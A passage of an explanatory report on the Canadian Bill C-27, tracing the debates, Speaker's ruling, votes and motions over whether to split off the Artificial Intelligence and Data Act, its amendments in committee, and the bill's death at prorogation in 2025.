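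The bank could now have seen that its loan system was high-impact. Champagne had named loans as an example in September. Parliament would have set the starting list of classes, but the government would have kept the flexibility it wanted, because the cabinet could still have added, changed or removed classes. Before doing so, it would have had to consider the effects on health, safety, human rights and society, and whether another law already covered the risk.

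Perkins got only part of what he wanted on the minister's powers. The letter acknowledged that many stakeholders thought the minister had too much power. Some also saw a conflict of interest, because his department would enforce AIDA while promoting economic development. The amendments would have moved the powers to demand information and carry out audits to the commissioner. The minister could have asked for an audit, but without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the commissioner would still have been an official in the minister's department, and the minister would have done the job himself if he appointed nobody. He would also have kept the power to order companies to fix problems or shut systems down.

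Under the new text, a developer would not have had to show compliance until a system went on the market or into use, which addressed most of Perkins's concern about university laboratories. The definition of AI dropped its list of techniques and covered systems that use a model to make inferences and generate output. This was close to a new definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries.

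The amendments also added rules for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, addressing the gap that Rempel Garner had exposed. Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, test its safeguards and hire a qualified outsider to check its compliance. If the system produced text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to use its best efforts to ensure that the public could identify the output as AI-generated.

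Much of the detail would still have come later. Under the text that Austin and colleagues set out, companies would have had to assess risks, choose safeguards and arrange human oversight "in accordance with the regulations". The maximum fines and prison terms stayed the same, and the cabinet would still have decided who imposed administrative penalties and how large they could be.

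## What would splitting the bill have meant, and what happened?

MPs who talked about splitting Bill C-27 meant three things. The Speaker could let them vote on AIDA separately while keeping the bill whole. The House could divide the bill into two or three bills that could each pass or fail separately. Or AIDA could be removed entirely, leaving the government to start again on AI. Perkins asked for all three at various times but got only the separate votes.

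| Option | Effect on AIDA | Who could do it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate votes | MPs vote on it apart from the privacy acts, after a single debate | The Speaker | Two votes on 24 April 2023 |
| Dividing the bill | It becomes a bill of its own, with its own final vote | The House | MPs moved motions in 2023 and 2024, but the bill stayed whole |
| Removing AIDA | Any AI law has to start again | The government, or a majority voting against Part 3 | Neither did so |

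### Perkins's conditions

Perkins moved between these options within a single speech on 28 November 2022. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca, he said that AIDA "really needs to be removed from this legislation". He then said it was reason enough to defeat the whole bill unless MPs could vote on it separately. His closing condition was stricter, requiring both a split and considerable amendments to the first two parts in committee.

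Nobody could have met that last condition in time, because committee amendments come only after the second-reading vote. Perkins could have let the bill go to committee and held his threat until third reading. In a debate on 28 March 2023, reproduced in openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022*, his fellow Conservative Ed Fast said he expected the party to "allow this bill to go to committee" and hoped that changes there would let Conservatives vote for it.

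Removing AIDA would not have won Perkins's support for the rest of the bill. He said the existing privacy law was "preferable to this ill-defined proposal".

### The Speaker's ruling

The separate votes came from Standing Order 69.1, a 2017 House rule on omnibus bills. It covers government bills that enact, amend or repeal more than one act and either have no common element or link unrelated matters. The Speaker can divide the question on such a bill for voting at second and third reading, but MPs still hold a single debate at each stage. Without the rule, an MP who supports one half of such a bill but opposes the other has to accept or reject both.

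Peter Julian, the NDP's House leader, invoked the rule in a point of order on 22 November 2022 (openparliament.ca, 2022). He accepted that the privacy act and the tribunal belonged together, since both came from Bill C-11, but said AIDA was new and had a different purpose. He relied on a 2018 ruling by then-Speaker Geoff Regan that the rule could apply even to measures in the same policy area if they were distinct enough.

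Andrew Scheer, the Conservative House leader, supported him that day in remarks posted on openparliament.ca. Regan had kept two parts of an environmental and energy bill together because each referred repeatedly to bodies and processes in the other. The only such reference Scheer found in AIDA was to the CPPA's definition of personal information. He also urged the Speaker to read the rule generously, because the House had adopted it to let members show which parts of a bill they supported.

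Perkins spoke briefly after him. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, he said AIDA was about "regulating an entirely new industry" and gave its powers to the minister, with no role for the Privacy Commissioner or the tribunal.

On 23 November, according to openparliament.ca (2022), the government replied that privacy linked all three parts of the bill and that MPs needed to consider them together because AI posed its own risks to personal information. This was a better argument against dividing the bill than against dividing the vote, since MPs would still have debated all three acts together under the rule.

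Perkins was still hoping for a favourable ruling when he spoke on 28 November, and the Speaker gave one that day. In the ruling, which is on openparliament.ca, the Speaker accepted that the use and protection of personal information was a broad theme of the whole bill. But the ruling found that Parts 1 and 2 were closely related to each other and not to Part 3, and that one shared definition was too weak a link to require a single vote. MPs would therefore vote once on the privacy act and the tribunal, and once on AIDA. If they rejected either, the Speaker would have the bill reprinted for the committee. This meant a majority could strike out AIDA at second reading and send the rest of the bill to committee without it.

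Green MP Elizabeth May did not think this was "good enough". According to openparliament.ca, she told the House that the committee might not be able to set aside witnesses to concentrate on AI. She wanted the opposition parties to keep the AI provisions as separate as possible so that MPs would have time to understand and amend them.

### Who else wanted to separate AIDA?

Other parties shared Perkins's view that AIDA was a separate matter. Marie-Hélène Gaudreau of the Bloc Québécois called C-27 "two bills in one" the day Perkins spoke. Brian Masse of the NDP later said he had asked Champagne in 2022 to separate the bill and deal with privacy first. According to openparliament.ca, Masse said on 7 March 2023 that the AI part was new and required "different processes", but he regretted that the Conservatives seemed unwilling even to send the bill to committee.

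Conservatives proposed different ways to divide the bill. On 28 March, Ted Falk suggested three bills, one for each act, although he also called the AI provisions "a good first step". On 20 April, in the debate recorded on openparliament.ca, Cheryl Gallant proposed taking out AIDA and sending it to a standing committee with AI added to its mandate. Lindsay Mathyssen of the NDP agreed the same day that splitting the bill in two might help, but she was referring to what could be done once it reached committee.

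The parties therefore disagreed mainly about how to vote on a bill that many of them wanted to divide. The Bloc and the NDP were willing to approve it first and fix it afterwards. Perkins told the House on 7 March that the Conservatives were opposing the bill, but they took longer to settle their position. Three weeks later, Falk said they would listen to the debate before deciding whether to send it to committee. By 20 April, Michael Cooper was saying they would vote against it.

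### Would defeat have cost the critics their amendments?

Bloc MP Jean-Denis Garon objected immediately after the November speech. He said Perkins had shown that the bill could be improved, yet the Conservatives wanted to defeat it to keep it out of committee, where the parties could find common ground. He suspected they were influenced by large corporations that would rather have no rules than imperfect ones.

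Perkins replied that the bill "needs to be defeated" if MPs did not get a separate vote on AI, because AIDA would hurt the economy. He rejected the suggestion of corporate influence, saying he had criticized the bill for putting companies' interests above personal privacy. He did not explain how MPs could amend the bill after defeating it.

Lamoureux put the same objection to Cooper in April, asking why the Conservatives would not at least let the bill reach committee when its principles were positive. Cooper answered that this would make sense if the bill were sound in principle and needed only a few amendments, but it was "fundamentally flawed". Second reading is a vote on principle, so that is a proper reason to vote no. Masse warned that if the House defeated the bill, MPs would have to trust the government to consult again and write another, and would lose the evidence of hundreds of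 witnesses who wanted to take part.

Garon and Masse were right that critics needed a bill still before Parliament to amend. Champagne made his concessions on AIDA, including the list of high-impact systems, during the committee's study. But in hindsight, defeating the bill would have done less harm than they feared, because it spent more than 20 months in committee and none of those amendments became law.

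### The votes of 24 April 2023

MPs approved Parts 1 and 2 by 205 votes to 109 and Part 3 (AIDA) by 203 to 112, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 183* (2023). The Liberals, the Bloc, the NDP and the Greens supported both, while the Conservatives, including Perkins, opposed both. openparliament.ca's *2nd reading of Bill C-27* shows this party split for the AIDA vote.

His votes were consistent with the end of his speech, since the House had neither divided nor amended the bill. They were less consistent with his answer to Garon, in which he had linked defeating the bill to the lack of a separate vote on AI. By April he had that vote, and his remaining reason to oppose Parts 1 and 2 was his objections to the privacy rules.

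The separate votes made almost no difference to how MPs voted. Kevin Vuong, an independent, was the only one to split his vote, supporting the first two parts, on privacy, and opposing AIDA.

Yet the Bloc and the NDP together could have removed AIDA that day, though neither could have done it alone. The Journals list 28 Bloc and 24 NDP members who voted for Part 3. Had all 52 voted against it, AIDA would have lost by 164 to 151, and only the privacy acts would have gone to committee. Both parties chose to keep AIDA and try to improve it, and the House sent all three acts to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology as one bill.

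### Perkins's second attempt

Perkins tried to divide the bill on 15 June 2023, before the committee had begun its study. The Conservatives' Motion 426 would have split the bill into three. The new question allowed him another full speech, which appears in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*.

Perkins argued that each act deserved its own study and its own vote. He treated the tribunal as a separate subject because the law firms he had consulted disagreed about whether it would speed up privacy cases or slow them down. He had also asked the committee's chair to arrange the hearings around the three acts. He gave his clearest indication of what he might have preferred to AIDA in an answer to a fellow Conservative. He said the United States and Britain were letting existing experts regulate AI, such as the transport departments that oversee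 the car industry, instead of creating a central agency under the industry department.

Lamoureux said the Conservatives wanted three bills so they would have more legislation to filibuster. Yves Perron of the Bloc also called the motion a stunt, although he understood the argument for dividing the bill and thought the committee could decide how to study it. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the debate took up time the House was due to spend finishing a child-care bill that needed only about 20 more minutes. Perkins blamed the government's scheduling and said it had waited about six months to open second-reading debate on C-27, but the wait was less than five months.

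The House moved on to other business at 2 p.m. without voting on the motion. The committee could still arrange its hearings act by act, but it could not divide the bill without the House's permission.

### What happened in committee

The committee opened its study on 26 September 2023, more than a year after the government introduced the bill. Michael Geist (2023), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reported that Champagne's department had not yet drafted the amendments he promised that day.

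This delayed the privacy study too. In October, department experts admitted that a letter from Champagne did not contain the final wording of his amendments to the CPPA, according to Tech Newsday's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. Perkins proposed adjourning the hearing, asking, "How will a witness testify if we can't see the legal wording?" Masse called the situation "a train wreck for no reason". Other members did not want to lose more time, so the committee spent the last 30 minutes of the hearing questioning the experts. The committee had planned to begin with privacy, but it still had all three acts before it as a single bill, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 089* (2023).

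The Conservatives returned to the House on 30 November with a motion to separate AIDA from the privacy parts. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2023), Ryan Williams said he had asked seven committee witnesses to rate AIDA from one to ten, and six had given it a one. The scores were strong criticism of the original act, but the witnesses had given them about three weeks earlier, before Champagne supplied the full text of his amendments on 28 November.

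Michelle Rempel Garner argued that splitting the bill would let privacy reform proceed while the government consulted again on AI and coordinated with its trading partners. She then moved to adjourn the debate, and the House rejected her motion. She told Lamoureux that adjourning would have allowed MPs to vote on the split, but a motion to adjourn debate normally postpones a question without a vote on it. In rejecting the motion, the House therefore did not vote against the split, but AIDA remained in the bill.

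Masse kept pressing for separation while the committee worked through the text. At one meeting, recorded on openparliament.ca, Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told him that the three acts would become stand-alone laws once Parliament passed them. Splitting the bill would therefore have changed how the acts passed more than what they required. The drafters would have needed to make a small change, replacing AIDA's one reference to the CPPA in case AIDA passed first.

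The committee reached clause-by-clause review, which Masse described in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024). He said a bill usually attracts a dozen amendments at most, but C-27 had more than 240. Members had gone through over 200 of them and the opposition parties had agreed on some changes, but the committee could not settle the dispute over the tribunal. He said the Liberals then filibustered their own bill for the last two meetings and never produced the further amendments they had promised. Lamoureux replied that opposition members had filibustered too.

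### The last attempt to split the bill

On 10 December 2024, Masse moved to give the committee the power to divide C-27 into Bill C-27A, containing the privacy act and the tribunal, and Bill C-27B, containing AIDA. He said the Canadian Chamber of Commerce supported separation and that the Privacy Commissioner saw benefits in handling the two subjects separately. He also cited a joint letter of 24 April in which groups including Amnesty International's Canadian section and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association called on the government to consult the public on AIDA and redraft it.

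The Speaker's 2022 ruling separated only the votes, so Masse still needed a motion two years later to split the bill. He claimed the NDP had already proved it could be split, because the Speaker had "allowed us to separate the bills".

Lamoureux defended what he called a holistic approach and warned that a split could stop one part from passing. That was possible, but keeping the parts together meant that a dispute over one could stop them all. By December 2024, a dispute over the tribunal had stalled the committee and held up AIDA as well.

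Masse's plan would have kept the tribunal in the same bill as the privacy act. It could have freed AIDA from the deadlock, but not the privacy reforms he wanted to rescue. The three-way split that Perkins had supported would have put the tribunal in its own bill, but MPs would still have had to rewrite the parts of the CPPA that relied on the tribunal.

The House debated the motion for about 45 minutes and did not vote on it that day, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 386* (2024). On 6 January 2025 the Governor General prorogued Parliament on the advice of Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. This ended the session, and C-27 died with its three parts still together.

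### Federal AI legislation since 2025

The government did not replace AIDA with a stand-alone AI bill in 2025. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as prime minister in March and appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence in May. Solomon said in June that he would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. His Bill C-36 of June 2026 revived the privacy reforms but not AIDA.
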